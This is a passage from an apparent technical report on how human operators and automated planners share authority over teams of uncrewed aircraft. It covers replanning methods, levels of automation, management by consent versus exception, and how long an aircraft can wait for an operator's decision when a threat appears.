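Buckman and colleagues compared the methods in 100 simulated missions. Eight aircraft first divided 80 sites, and then eight new sites appeared one after another. For partial replanning, the aircraft initially released 24 sites. Full replanning took the most rounds and no reset took the fewest. Releasing the 24 lowest bids in the whole team took a number in between. When each aircraft instead released a fixed number of its own lowest bids, the team was faster on average than with full replanning, but just as slow in some missions. In one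 run illustrated in the paper, the aircraft settled on a new division after a quarter of a second of simulated time.

The new sites generally added more to the score with partial replanning than with no reset, and nearly as much as with full replanning. The results varied widely, and the paper shows them only in charts, without percentages. One reason for the variation is that full replanning is also greedy and can miss the best division. The aircraft could also take on more sites than there were, which favours leaving the old tasks alone. The researchers expect partial and full replanning to have a more consistent advantage when vehicles are close to the most tasks they can take.

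The experiment added new tasks but did not change the weights of existing ones. Raising the weight of a site that nobody has taken is much like adding a new site, so the method should work for the order about S3. Lowering a weight is harder. If the operator cuts S1 to a quarter of its value, S1 is worth only 2 to A, but the team's records still show a bid of 8. Partial replanning would then release B's S2 first and leave A on its way to S1, although A could earn 3 at S3 with the original weights. The vehicles would have to recalculate their old bids before choosing which tasks to release. Buckman and colleagues left task information that changes over time to future work.

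Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of messages. Aznar, Pujol and Díez (2026) write in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* that messages can become a bottleneck in large teams or on slow links. In their method, robots negotiate when something significant happens. Lott and Honary also describe a 2025 version of the bundle algorithm in which vehicles send no messages while their information about bids and winners hasn't changed.

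### Replanning at once or in batches

Collecting several changes and dealing with them together can also save effort. Lott and Honary gave their four simulated robots eight sites at the start and 42 more at random times. The robots either learned of each new site immediately or only when two, four or eight had accumulated.

When a new site appeared about every 13 seconds, waiting for four new sites before replanning increased the average time until a robot visited a new site by 20 to 24 seconds. Nearly all of the increase came from waiting for the batch to fill. Limiting the wait to ten seconds reduced the delay considerably. With one allocation method, the average was 14 seconds with immediate replanning, 34 seconds with batches of four, and 21 seconds with batches and the limit.

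Batching can save computation, but the saving is small on a modern onboard computer. With new sites arriving every 1.7 seconds on average, batches with a time limit reduced the same method's total computing time, across all four robots and the whole mission, from 1.7 to 1.4 seconds, but delayed the average visit by 1.4 seconds. In 11 of 48 comparisons, batching increased the amount of calculation.

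The result was very different on a cheap microcontroller, where the calculations delayed the robots. In four missions, batches of four cut the total time from 353 to 142 seconds and the average time robots took to reach the sites from 62 to 38 seconds. This was the most favourable complete case that Lott and Honary found, but four missions is a very small sample.

Orders from a commander usually arrive minutes apart, which is closest to the case where batching did worst. Unless the vehicles have very weak processors, there is little reason to delay a change of priority to batch it with others.

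### Thresholds against constant switching

A planner that reconsiders every assignment each second can keep a vehicle from finishing any of its tasks. Suppose an aircraft is halfway between two equally important sites, each 12 minutes away, and rewards shrink by 3 per cent per minute. After it has flown west for one second, the western site is two seconds closer than the eastern one, which makes it only 0.1 per cent more valuable.

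If the targets are moving and the sensors are imprecise, the estimated scores may easily fluctuate by 1 per cent from one second to the next. The aircraft then turns east, and perhaps west again soon after. If it replanned once a minute instead, the western site would be about 6 per cent ahead by the first review, and a 1 per cent fluctuation could no longer reverse the decision.

In a team, one switch can cause others. A vehicle that loses a task releases all its later ones, and the other vehicles that bid for them may have to rearrange their own plans. If the operator has to approve each new plan, that also takes attention. Cummings and colleagues point out that a planner will rank one plan above another for a 1 per cent improvement, although the people concerned might consider the two equally good.

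A threshold prevents the vehicles from switching plans for small gains. Clare and colleagues, for example, required a 5 per cent gain before the replan button lit up. Several gains of 2 per cent still eventually add up to more than the threshold, because the planner compares each new plan with the one in force.

A percentage of the total score is a poor test of whether a single task matters. In the three-site mission, the operator's change raises the score from 15 to 20, far above the threshold. If the same sites were part of a mission worth 400 points, the gain of 5 points would be just over 1 per cent and the button would not light up. OPS-USERS operators could open the comparison screen at any time, but someone who had learned to wait for the light might not. The planner would be safer if it showed the effect of every change the operator makes and applied the threshold only to its own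 suggestions.

Vehicles can also finish their current tasks before taking new ones. Lott and Honary's robots kept their current destination and route if these were still valid when new sites became known. This prevents an aircraft from turning back and forth, but an urgent order may have to wait until the aircraft has finished a minor task.

### How often operators replan

Cummings and colleagues used OPS-USERS to study how often operators should review new plans and whether operators improve on the planner. Each of 31 people directed four vehicles in three ten-minute missions, with a prompt to replan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The planner could usually offer a new plan every ten seconds, but the software held each one until the next prompt.

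Only nine people consistently followed the instruction to review the plans when prompted. The researchers compared these nine with one "perfectly obedient" operator, who completed 27 missions, accepted every plan and never added a search task. The nine changed about 30 per cent of the plans they saw.

| Result | The nine participants compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30 per cent more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
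| Targets found | Up to 50 per cent more, and over 20 per cent more at every interval |
| Time spent tracking targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The people seem to have judged well when to return to ground the vehicles had already searched, which would explain why they found more targets even when they didn't cover more area. Tracking depends on quick calculations, and the planner already tracked targets 79 to 99 per cent of the time.

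The 50 per cent figure comes from nine operators who worked well with the planner. They performed significantly better than the other 22, whom the researchers left out of this comparison. An average operator may therefore add much less, and the experiment doesn't rule out that some operators make the planner's results worse.

The time between prompts had no significant overall effect, but in direct comparisons the nine searched less area and found fewer targets with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds. The vehicles searched when they had no other task, and new tracking and attack tasks had to wait for the next replan, so less frequent replanning may have left more time for searching and less for other work.

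Cummings, Clare and Hart reported in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010) that rapid replanning could overload operators and lead to poorer results. Operators who ignored the prompts to replan and often replanned on their own initiative had a higher workload and got poorer results from the vehicles. The nine who followed the prompts were busy only 44 per cent of the time on average, with no significant difference between the prompting intervals. Poor results were also associated with negative attitudes to uncrewed aircraft, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the replanning itself.

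In a further experiment, operators could adjust how often the prompts appeared, and most did. Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that with more replanning, the vehicles destroyed more targets but tracked targets less well. The best interval between prompts therefore depends on the commander's priorities, and may change when the priority shifts from tracking targets to destroying them.

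Operators may not find that interval on their own. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) found in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that operators tended to favour particular intervals, but that the initial setting also influenced their later choices.

### When it helps to wait before giving a command

Research on robot swarms also supports waiting between commands. A swarm is a large group of simple robots that follow local rules, such as keeping a certain distance from their neighbours. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that an operator may need to let the swarm settle under these rules before giving the next command. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* gives a formal definition, in which the swarm may perform better if the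 operator waits after one command before giving another.

Delaying a command can save time. Suppose a robot's speed in metres per second is always a tenth of its distance in metres from its goal, so it slows down as it approaches. It starts at 0 metres and is heading for a goal at 100 metres when the operator decides that it should stop at 10 metres instead. If the operator sends the new goal immediately, the robot sets off at 1 metre per second and takes 30 seconds to get within half a metre of it. If the operator waits, the robot sets off towards the original goal at 10 metres per second and reaches the 10-metre mark after about one second. Sending the new goal at that moment stops the robot there.

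Finding the right moment to redirect many moving robots is difficult, and people are not very good at it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* describes a test that compares people's timing with the calculated optimum when they redirect a swarm from one shape to another.

This mechanism hardly applies to A and B. They fly at roughly constant speed however far away their goal is, so continuing towards the old site gets them to the new one sooner only if the new one is on the way. A small team may also need time to settle its auction, but in OPS-USERS that took less than a second. The poorer search results with prompts every 30 seconds aren't clear evidence of neglect benevolence, because the operators' workload and the vehicles' spare time could explain them.

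Waiting to change a priority can still help a small team if its planner doesn't look far enough ahead. Choi and colleagues also describe a simpler auction in which each vehicle holds only one task at a time. Suppose B has enough fuel for two sites and is one minute from S2 when the operator triples the weight of S3. In the simpler auction, B turns toward S3 at once, because S3 now scores 12 and S2 scores 7. If the operator waited one minute before making the change, B would photograph both sites.

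With the bundle algorithm, the operator can send the order immediately. If photographing S2 first delays S3 by two minutes, B loses about 0.7 of S3's 12 points but gains about 7 for S2, so it finishes S2 before turning towards S3.

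## Dividing authority between the operator and the vehicles

When the auction assigns B to S3 and leaves S2 without an aircraft, B could turn at once, turn unless the operator objects within 20 seconds, or stay on its old course until the operator agrees. The three cases have the same weights and bids and differ only in the authority level, which matters most when the operator is too busy to answer.

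### Sheridan and Verplank's scale

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT set out ten levels of automation in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, list them roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
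| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Lists a few of them |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time |
| 7 | Acts, then reports what it did |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and decides for itself whether to report |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception. The steps on the scale transfer very different amounts of authority. From level 2 to level 4 the computer's advice only becomes narrower, and from level 7 to level 9 only its reports change. But the step from 5 to 6 gives the computer every decision that the operator doesn't get to in time.

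The scale also does not specify what the person and the computer are deciding. Aircraft described as "at level 6" may be free to choose their own camera angles or free to fire, and few commanders would regard those as the same degree of authority.

### PACT

British researchers working on decision aids for fighter pilots used a shorter scale called PACT, for Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks. It runs from fully manual to fully automatic, with four levels of assistance between:

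| Level | Computer | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Gives no help | Does the task |
| At call | Advises when asked | Does the task |
| Advisory | Advises without being asked | Decides and acts |
| In support | Proposes an action and waits | Authorizes it or not |
| Direct support | Announces an action, then carries it out | Can revoke it |
| Automatic | Does the task | Can interrupt |

PACT's "in support" level corresponds to Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, and "direct support" to their level 6. PACT does not distinguish between their levels 7, 8 and 9, so a designer who sets a task to automatic must decide separately what the aircraft should report.

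PACT levels apply to individual tasks, so a pilot can, for example, leave navigation on automatic and keep the weapons at a level that requires authorization.

### A level for each kind of decision

For aircraft A and B, and for an armed aircraft that might join them, the levels could look like this:

| Decision | Possible level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Direct support | A poor detour usually costs only minutes, and the operator can reverse it |
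| Which aircraft visits which site | In support | The new division may drop a site that the commander wants |
| Where to point the camera | Automatic | The camera has to follow every turn of the aircraft |
| Firing a weapon | In support | Nobody can reverse a strike |

If one level applied to the whole aircraft, an operator who insisted on approving each strike would also have to approve each camera movement. OPS-USERS avoided this by leaving decisions about weapons to the operator and decisions about paths to the vehicles. Grosvenor and colleagues recommend a similar division for larger teams of aircraft. People would keep control of the mission's intent, constraints, exceptions and authorization, while the aircraft would handle estimation, coordination and movement that cannot wait.

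Designers can also divide a single decision into stages. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for supervising fleets of drones, notes that researchers often set the level of autonomy separately for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For example, the software might look for a missing hiker and mark possible sightings by itself, but need the operator's approval to divert an aircraft from another search area.

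The settings affect one another, however. If the camera is on automatic, the aircraft's software chooses which pictures the operator sees before approving a strike. An operator who formally makes the final decision on the weapon may therefore depend entirely on evidence the software selected.

### Consent and exception

If the operator overlooks a request, the team loses a useful action under management by consent, but may carry out a harmful one under management by exception. Suppose the planner makes 100 proposals, five of them bad. The operator recognizes every bad proposal they read but has time to read only 80, and good and bad proposals are equally likely to go unread.

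| | Good proposals carried out | Bad proposals carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 76 | 0 |
| Exception | 95 | 1 |

Exception is better here unless the harm from one bad action outweighs the benefit of 19 good ones. It probably doesn't when the decision is the order in which two aircraft photograph bridges, but it easily could when weapons are involved. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Patriot air-defence systems, which crews often run in highly automated modes equivalent to level 6. During the war with Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

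The table assumes that the operator checks the same number of proposals under both arrangements, which real operators may not do. Ruff and colleagues compared the arrangements in two simulation studies, which Mitchell and colleagues summarize. In the first study, operators with one, two or four aircraft performed better and had better situation awareness under consent than under exception or manual control.

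The second study, with two or four aircraft, found no significant difference between management by consent and management by exception. Participants used exception much like consent, consistently carrying out the software's announced action themselves before the countdown ended. Either they didn't trust the software to act or they were approving its recommendations without much thought, and the results don't show which. In a follow-up with four aircraft, shorter time limits for objecting raised workload and worsened performance. Management by exception therefore doesn't necessarily relieve the operator, who may treat every countdown as a task with a deadline.

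### QinetiQ's three kinds of goal

Baxter and Richards (2010), of the British defence company QinetiQ, approached the problem through the goals that an autonomous system pursues. They distinguished goals by who sets them and whether they need approval:

- **Goals that the operator specifies.** "Photograph S3" would be one. The operator has already authorized it by giving the order.
- **Goals that the system proposes.** If A's camera picks up a damaged bridge on the way to S1, the system might propose a closer look. It needs the operator's approval before it pursues the goal.
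- **Internal goals.** The system sets these for itself to accomplish the others, and they need no approval. Climbing a little to keep the radio link would be an example.

This scheme covers how a new aim enters the mission, which a scale of levels doesn't. But the third category needs limits, because an internal goal can displace one that the operator specified. A climb burns fuel, and enough small climbs could leave A with too little to visit S3. The planner would have to treat such a conflict as a proposal and refer it to the operator.

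For a proposal that gets no answer, the QinetiQ system had three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Effect of silence | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at once | The aircraft starts without waiting | Turning a camera towards a new radio signal |
| Approved after a delay | The operator has a limited time to object | A short detour over a damaged bridge |
| Rejected after a delay | The request lapses | Taking an aircraft away from its assigned site |

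The last outcome is a form of consent with a time limit. Silence never leads to action, but the limit still has some value because it clears outdated requests from the display, such as a proposal to inspect a bridge that the aircraft passed 20 kilometres ago.

In trials, the operators felt pressed to answer. When they were unsure about a proposal, they rejected it, and then found that the system had suppressed it. Rejecting it must have seemed cautious, since that kept the aircraft from doing anything unexpected. But the system treated "I can't tell yet" the same as "I don't want this", so a proposal rejected for lack of information would no longer be available when the information arrived.

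Longer time limits would reduce the pressure on operators but would not give them the information they need. An operator who does not know whether a vehicle near S2 is an ambulance or a missile launcher will not find out by looking at the same icon for another minute. QinetiQ changed the design so that the system gathers the evidence the operator needs to decide. In the example, the aircraft would first obtain a clear picture of the vehicle and then present the picture with the proposal.

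An aircraft can reduce uncertainty by collecting more evidence, but this takes time and fuel, and near an enemy position a closer look may be the most dangerous part of the job. Collecting evidence therefore needs its own authority level. A "not yet" button, which keeps a proposal pending until something relevant changes, would help when collecting more evidence would take too much time or fuel or be too dangerous.

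### An experiment with four levels

Mitchell and colleagues tested different levels of automation in a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Each participant supervised four armed aircraft that flew their planned routes by themselves. An order listed the targets and the short period in which an aircraft had to hit each one. Participants had to follow changes to this order, keep the aircraft away from threats and answer questions in a chat window.

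Twelve people took part, nine of them Air Force officers or officer trainees. Nine had piloting experience, though none had more than slight experience with uncrewed aircraft. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person used one of four versions of the display, which left only three people per version:

| Version | Level | Help with planning | Arming and firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of deadlines and arrival times | By the operator |
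| Passive | 2 | The same information as coloured timelines | By the operator |
| Active | 4 | Timelines, with warnings of busy periods and advice on postponing deadlines | By the operator |
| Super active | 6 | Timelines | By the computer, unless the operator vetoed it |

In the super active version, a box with a countdown appeared up to 30 seconds before an aircraft armed or fired. Everyone completed two half-hour missions in random order, one with seven events that called for a new plan and one with 13. These events included new targets, new threats and a failure that forced an aircraft to return to base.

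The four versions differ in which decisions the computer helps with, so they do not form a scale of increasing authority over a single decision. The active version advised on deadlines. The super active version, at level 6, dropped that advice and took over the weapons, the one decision that most designers would reserve for a person. The operator changed routes manually in all four versions, although most designers would automate that task. No version operated at level 5, so the experiment did not compare management by exception with management by consent.

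### Performance and wrongful strikes

The super active version had the best overall results. The researchers scored each mission from 0 to 1,000, giving credit for targets destroyed and damage assessments completed, and deducting points for hits on the aircraft, late returns and strikes on the wrong targets. In the mission with 13 events, people with the super active version scored significantly higher than those with the active version, but their lead over the manual and passive versions was not significant. With seven events, no version was significantly better than another.

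The weakness of the super active version was that aircraft fired at targets the participants should have spared. The report's summary refers to friendly targets, but the experiment counted strikes on targets that a message from headquarters had already removed from the order. There were eight such strikes, one in the slower missions and seven in the faster ones.

Part of that increase came from having more chances to make the mistake, because the faster mission normally removed three targets and the slower one two. Across 12 people, there were about seven wrongful strikes in 36 chances on the faster mission, compared with one in 24 on the slower one, which is still a much higher rate.

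The differences between the versions are far less clear. The manual version had the most wrongful strikes, followed by the super active version, and the passive and active versions tied for the fewest. But with eight wrongful strikes among 12 people, the statistical test gave a p-value of 0.88, so differences at least this large would be very common even if the version had no effect. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that management by exception causes more wrongful strikes than firing by hand.

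It shows two ways such strikes can happen. In the manual version, people were busy scanning both screens and carrying out each step, and an order to spare a target often came shortly before the attack was due. In the super active version, they let the computer arm and fire without watching it closely, and several times failed to stop it.

The same people correctly cancelled arming or firing in 13 other cases. They used the veto box in only five of these, and more often removed the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. The researchers think the operators saw planning as their own job and weapons as the computer's. If that is right, a veto button beside a countdown is a poor safeguard on its own. An order to spare a target should immediately remove that target from every aircraft's plan, and the aircraft should need new authorization before attacking it.

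The overall score also depended on how the researchers weighted mistakes. A wrongful strike subtracted 45 points before scaling, the value of an average target. An operator who hit two extra targets and one that headquarters had withdrawn therefore gained points overall. A commander who considered any strike on a withdrawn target a failed mission would need a different formula, perhaps with a separate priority class, and that might change the ranking of the four versions.

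### Aircraft that wait for the operator

The researchers also measured how long the aircraft waited for attention and separated the waits by cause. An aircraft might wait while the operator worked on its problem, while the operator dealt with another aircraft, or because the operator hadn't noticed that it needed anything.

| Cause of waiting | Share with 7 events | Share with 13 events |
|---|---|---|
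| Operator working on the problem | 32% | 17% |
| Operator busy with another aircraft | 5% | 11% |
| Operator hadn't noticed | 63% | 72% |

The super active version had the shortest total waiting time, as one would expect when aircraft don't need permission to fire. But in every version, most of the waiting came from problems the operator hadn't noticed. A faster approval button would have saved little of that time, because operators can't approve requests they haven't seen. Waiting also limits how many aircraft one person can direct.

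More waiting caused by operator inattention was associated with lower mission scores (a correlation of −0.89). Part of this correlation comes from how the two were measured, because a missed target both reduced the score and counted as 30 seconds of waiting.

A similar problem affects the finding that people with the super active version had the best understanding of the current situation. The researchers had planned to measure situation awareness by asking questions during the mission, but the answers disagreed with the researchers' ratings of the participants, so they used the ratings instead. Two of the four things they rated were targets missed through inattention and the time aircraft spent idle at a target. A computer that fires by itself improves both, even if the operator is not paying attention.

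Automatic firing didn't clearly leave people with more spare attention either. Operators using the super active version answered chat questions no faster, overall, than those who did everything by hand. The researchers suggest that the super active group had to work harder to keep track of aircraft whose actions they no longer carried out themselves.

### A planning aid that made things worse

The active version was a simple case of mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a computer both contribute to the plan. Its software searched the timelines for periods when several aircraft would be arming, firing or assessing damage at once, highlighted them, and recommended which deadline to postpone. The operator could then ask headquarters for the delay.

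Users of the active version had the lowest mission scores and the poorest situation awareness in the faster mission, although researchers had expected this kind of collaboration to work well. These users requested more delays than people with the other versions, and could spend a long time trying to get a single one.

The chance that headquarters would agree depended on how early the request came:

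chance of approval = 1 − e^(−t/450)

Here t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. A request made 15 minutes ahead had an 86 per cent chance of success, compared with 49 per cent at five minutes and 12 per cent at one minute. The participants knew that early requests were more likely to succeed, but they did not know the formula. Each reply took five seconds, during which they could not make another request.

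Repeated requests could get the operator a delay for a single target. By this formula, an operator who first asked a minute before the deadline and tried again every five seconds had about a 58 per cent chance of getting the delay in time. But that used up the whole minute, with three other aircraft in the air. A delay at one target also made the aircraft late for the targets that followed, and following the software's advice sometimes created a new conflict while removing the old one.

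Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the highlighting tempted people to perfect the whole schedule when they needed to deal with the next few minutes. This explanation comes largely from watching three people work, and the researchers warn that the result may be specific to their design. Their software highlighted any number of busy periods and did not show how uncertain its predictions were. A planner that marked only the next serious conflict might have helped.

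The timelines also led many operators to neglect the map. Linegang and colleagues, who worked on DARPA's MICA programme, had recommended combining a timeline with a map because operators found it hard to follow a mission in both space and time. In the 2005 experiment, however, many people using the passive and active versions looked almost exclusively at the timeline. They flew aircraft straight through threat areas that the map showed clearly, and sometimes tried to fire when the aircraft was at a different target. Those using the manual version had to compare times on two screens, so they kept looking at the map.

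In another MICA study, Roth and colleagues found that operators could understand the plans that automated controllers produced but not the reasons for them, so they couldn't judge how good a plan was or predict what would happen if they changed it. An operator in that position has little basis for approving or rejecting a plan. If the operator and the software are to plan together, the software must show why it dropped S2, for instance that B lacks fuel for both sites, so that the operator can decide whether to change the fuel reserve or the priorities.

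### Who may change the level

Participants in the 2005 experiment kept the same version for both missions. In practice, a level that suits a quiet search may be wrong ten minutes later, when three requests arrive together. The operator or the system could change the level, or a rule could transfer a single decision when nobody answers.

If the operator sets the levels, it is clear who gave the vehicles their authority. But ten aircraft with separate levels for route, task, camera and weapon have 40 settings, and the operator is least able to adjust them during an emergency. A few prepared combinations, such as one for searching and another for escorting a convoy, would make this manageable.

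Every change also requires the operator to understand a new division of work. *FleetScape* describes such transitions as among the most demanding moments in supervisory control and points to two dangers. The first is that an operator who has had little to do may be slow to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The second is mode error, in which the system behaves differently from what the operator expects. For example, the operator may expect B to ask before it leaves S2 when B has already gone, or may expect B to leave by itself when B is circling and waiting for approval.

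*FleetScape* adds that most existing map-like displays fix the operator at one point on the scale. Some are for flying a single drone by hand, others are for planning a whole fleet's mission, and few let the operator switch smoothly between the two without losing sight of the mission. A display that allowed this would need to keep A and the three sites in view when the operator has to take over B because its camera is failing.

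### Passing a decision on

Scerri and colleagues worked on software that passes control of a single decision from one party to another on a schedule, which they called a transfer-of-control strategy. In a simple strategy, the software asks a person, waits for a set time and then decides itself. In a longer one, it might ask a second person before deciding, or change the circumstances to gain time.

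They developed the idea with software assistants that arranged meetings for a research group. An earlier version showed why a plain time limit is not enough. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly meeting because its user hadn't answered in time. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Postponing the decision was sensible at first, but each delay inconvenienced everyone else who was waiting.

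For the uncrewed aircraft, a schedule might look like this:

1. B asks the operator whether to leave S2 for S3.
2. If no answer comes within 30 seconds, it asks a second operator.
3. After another 30 seconds, it circles at a point from which it can still reach either site.
4. When it has only enough fuel left for one site and the flight home, it follows the standing order, which might be to keep the old plan.

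How long each step should last depends on how much waiting gains and loses. Suppose the operator's choice would on average be worth six points more than B's own, the chance of an answer is one in 30 each second, and each second of delay loses 0.1 points. Another second of waiting then gains 6/30, or 0.2 points, on average and loses only 0.1, so B should wait. If each second of delay lost 0.3 points, B should not have asked at all.

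If these numbers stay constant, B should either wait until an answer comes or decide immediately. A time limit only makes sense if they change during the wait. Delay may become more harmful, for example when B passes the last point from which it can reach S3 in daylight. An answer may also become less likely as the silence continues, since an operator who hasn't replied after a minute has quite possibly not seen the request. A fixed 30-second limit for every kind of decision doesn't account for either change, although it is easier for the operator to remember.

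### Should the system raise its own authority?

The main argument for letting the system change the settings is that an operator too busy to answer requests is also too busy to change them. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1999 Predator accident in Bosnia. Ice formed on the aircraft, and the extra work delayed the crew's response beyond the critical point. In their view, automatic flight control would have prevented the accident.

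A system could also estimate the operator's workload and help before requests go unanswered. Wilson and Russell, whose study Mitchell and colleagues also summarize, used bodily signals to detect when people were overloaded as they identified targets for an uncrewed combat aircraft. With help at those moments, participants hit more targets and missed fewer weapon release points. But the help was to slow the aircraft down, which gave people more time without giving the software more authority. The study shows that timely help can work, but not whether transferring authority would have worked as well, and an aircraft with a strict deadline can't always slow down.

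The best argument against giving the system more authority when the operator is silent comes from the QinetiQ trials, where operators rejected proposals because they were unsure. The software cannot distinguish an operator who hesitates out of doubt from one who is busy, so it may take more authority over exactly the decisions that the operator has doubts about. An adversary could also exploit the rule by creating enough false alarms to keep the operator occupied until the aircraft stop requesting approval.

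Such a change also gives the operator a transition to handle when they have the least attention to spare. If the new level appears only as a small icon, mode errors are likely. Returning authority needs just as much care, because suddenly handing back ten decisions that the operator has lost track of may do more harm than letting the system keep them for another minute.

These objections matter much less for some decisions than for others. If B raises its own authority over routes and takes an unnecessary detour, the operator can send it back. The commander could allow such increases in authority in advance, within a stated area and fuel limit, provided that each change appears prominently on the display and lapses after a few minutes. A mistake with weapons is permanent, and law and policy may restrict the decision however busy the operator is. Based on their results, Mitchell and colleagues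 similarly wanted to keep management by exception for routine work because it performed well, but to use a different level or some other safeguard for the few actions that could lead to a wrong strike.

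## Responding to a threat that appears during the mission

Military planners call a danger that was unknown when they made the plan a pop-up threat. For example, B is flying to S3, now the most important site, when its receiver picks up an unexpected radar. If the radar guides anti-aircraft missiles, B has to turn before it comes within their range, but turning away only wastes time and fuel if the radar belongs to a harbour. The operator may know which it is, but may also be busy with A for the next two minutes.

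### From detection to report

A receiver can often detect a radar before the radar can detect the aircraft, because the signal only has to travel one way to reach the receiver. A single reading usually gives the radar's direction but not its distance, so B has to take several readings as it flies or combine its own reading with one from A.

The software then classifies the radar, for example by comparing its signal with a library of known types. Even a good classifier raises many false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose one radar in ten guides missiles, and the classifier correctly flags 95 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. In 1,000 encounters, it raises 95 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so about 68 per cent of its alarms are correct.

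The planner estimates the danger from the 0.68 probability that the radar is real. If flying past a real missile radar would bring B down 22 per cent of the time, the risk after an alarm is 0.68 × 0.22, or about 15 per cent. The planner can work with that number alone, but the operator also needs to see how it was calculated, because someone who knows the area may be able to tell whether the radar is real. The risk then drops to zero or rises to 22 per cent.

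After choosing a response, B has to report it. The report should include what B detected, how certain the classification is, what B has already done, which tasks are now late, and the latest time at which an answer can still change anything. B should also send the radar's position directly to A, which may otherwise have to discover the radar itself, perhaps from much closer.

### What each response commits

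The possible responses differ in how much they use up and whether the operator can undo them:

| Response | What it commits | Can the operator undo it? | Usual authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade, by a sharp turn or a descent | Seconds and a little fuel | Nearly always | The aircraft |
| Take another route | Minutes and more fuel | Yes, while fuel lasts | The aircraft, within limits |
| Give up a task | A result that the commander wanted | Only for a while | The operator, or a standing order |
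| Reassign tasks | The work of other aircraft | Partly | The operator, or a standing order |
| Use force | Possibly lives | Never | A person |

In *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026) draw a similar distinction for uncrewed cargo aircraft. A tactical response deals with the immediate situation without first changing the mission's goals, as when an aircraft flies around a weather front. A strategic response drops, adds or reorders goals, or ends the mission. Evading and rerouting are tactical in this sense, while giving up and reassigning tasks are strategic.

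Designers usually let the threatened aircraft evade on its own because it has the newest information about its position, a few seconds may decide whether it survives, and an unnecessary turn does little harm. Force is harder to delegate because a mistake is permanent and the aircraft may lack information that headquarters has, such as who else is near the target. An aircraft that can turn away also rarely needs to attack a radar to survive.

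The boundary between the two middle cases is less obvious. A nine-minute detour is a routing change if B has fuel to spare, but if it uses the fuel B needs for S3, B has in effect given up a task. A workable limit is to let B choose any route that keeps all its tasks and deadlines, and to require it to ask a human as soon as it would have to drop a task or miss a deadline.

Reassigning a task can also pass on the danger. If aircraft B drops task S3 because of the radar, aircraft A may bid 9 for it, a value it calculated before anyone knew about the radar. The auction then sends a second aircraft towards the same missiles. To prevent this, the vehicles have to share information about the threat before they reassign the task.

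### The time budget

Suppose the radar is 12 km ahead of B, and its missiles can hit aircraft within 3 km. B flies at 60 metres per second, so it reaches the edge of the danger zone after 9,000 / 60 = 150 seconds. Whether it can wait for the operator depends on how long everything else takes:

| Step | Operator free after 60 seconds | Operator free after 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the radar | 5 | 5 |
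| Send the question and receive the answer | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for the operator | 60 | 120 |
| Operator decides | 30 | 30 |
| Turn away | 20 | 20 |
| **Total seconds** | **119** | **179** |

In the first case B completes its turn with 31 seconds to spare. In the second it is 29 seconds late and could be up to 1.7 km inside the danger zone. The general rule is that B can wait for an answer only if

c + l + w + d + u ≤ (D − r) / v

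Here c is the time for classification, l for the link, w for waiting until the operator is free, d for the decision and u for the turn. D is the distance to the radar, r the danger radius and v the speed. The times other than w add up to 59 seconds, so B can wait up to 91 seconds for the operator.

This limit changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Seconds available | Longest possible wait |
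|---|---|---|
| As above | 150 | 91 |
| B slows to 45 metres per second | 200 | 141 |
| The missiles reach 6 km | 100 | 41 |
| B flies at 120 metres per second | 75 | 16 |
| B first detects the radar at 7 km | 67 | 8 |

Slowing down would let B wait for the operator who is busy for two minutes. But if B detects the radar from less than about 6.5 km, even an idle operator is too slow. The third row shows that misidentifying the type of missile can remove more than half of the permitted wait.

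The formula is slightly cautious because it assumes that B flies straight on during the turn. A 90-degree turn lasting 20 seconds brings B about 760 metres closer to the radar, rather than the assumed 1,200, which leaves about seven seconds in reserve. This margin is small compared with the uncertainty about w, because B can't know exactly when the operator will be free, although the ground station could estimate this from the number of requests in the queue.

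B can still ask a question when it isn't sure it will get an answer. It sends the question as soon as it has classified the radar, and starts its turn if it has heard nothing after 130 seconds. The distance and speed determine this timeout.

### Turning first and asking afterwards

In many cases B would do better to turn aside as soon as it has classified the radar, circle outside the danger zone, and then ask the operator. The answer no longer has to reach B within 130 seconds, and if the radar belongs to a harbour, B has lost only the time it spent circling.

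This works only if the move is reversible. A turn may take B within range of another radar, and a convoy at S3 won't wait. Other pilots may not expect the manoeuvre. Nagarajan and colleagues make this point about aircraft that climb to regain a lost link, which their operators can predict but other airspace users who don't know that the link has failed cannot. An adversary could also switch on cheap transmitters to keep the aircraft circling until they run out of fuel. B therefore needs a limit on how long it may circle and a standing order for what to do when that time runs out.

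### A new threat and the operator's latest priorities

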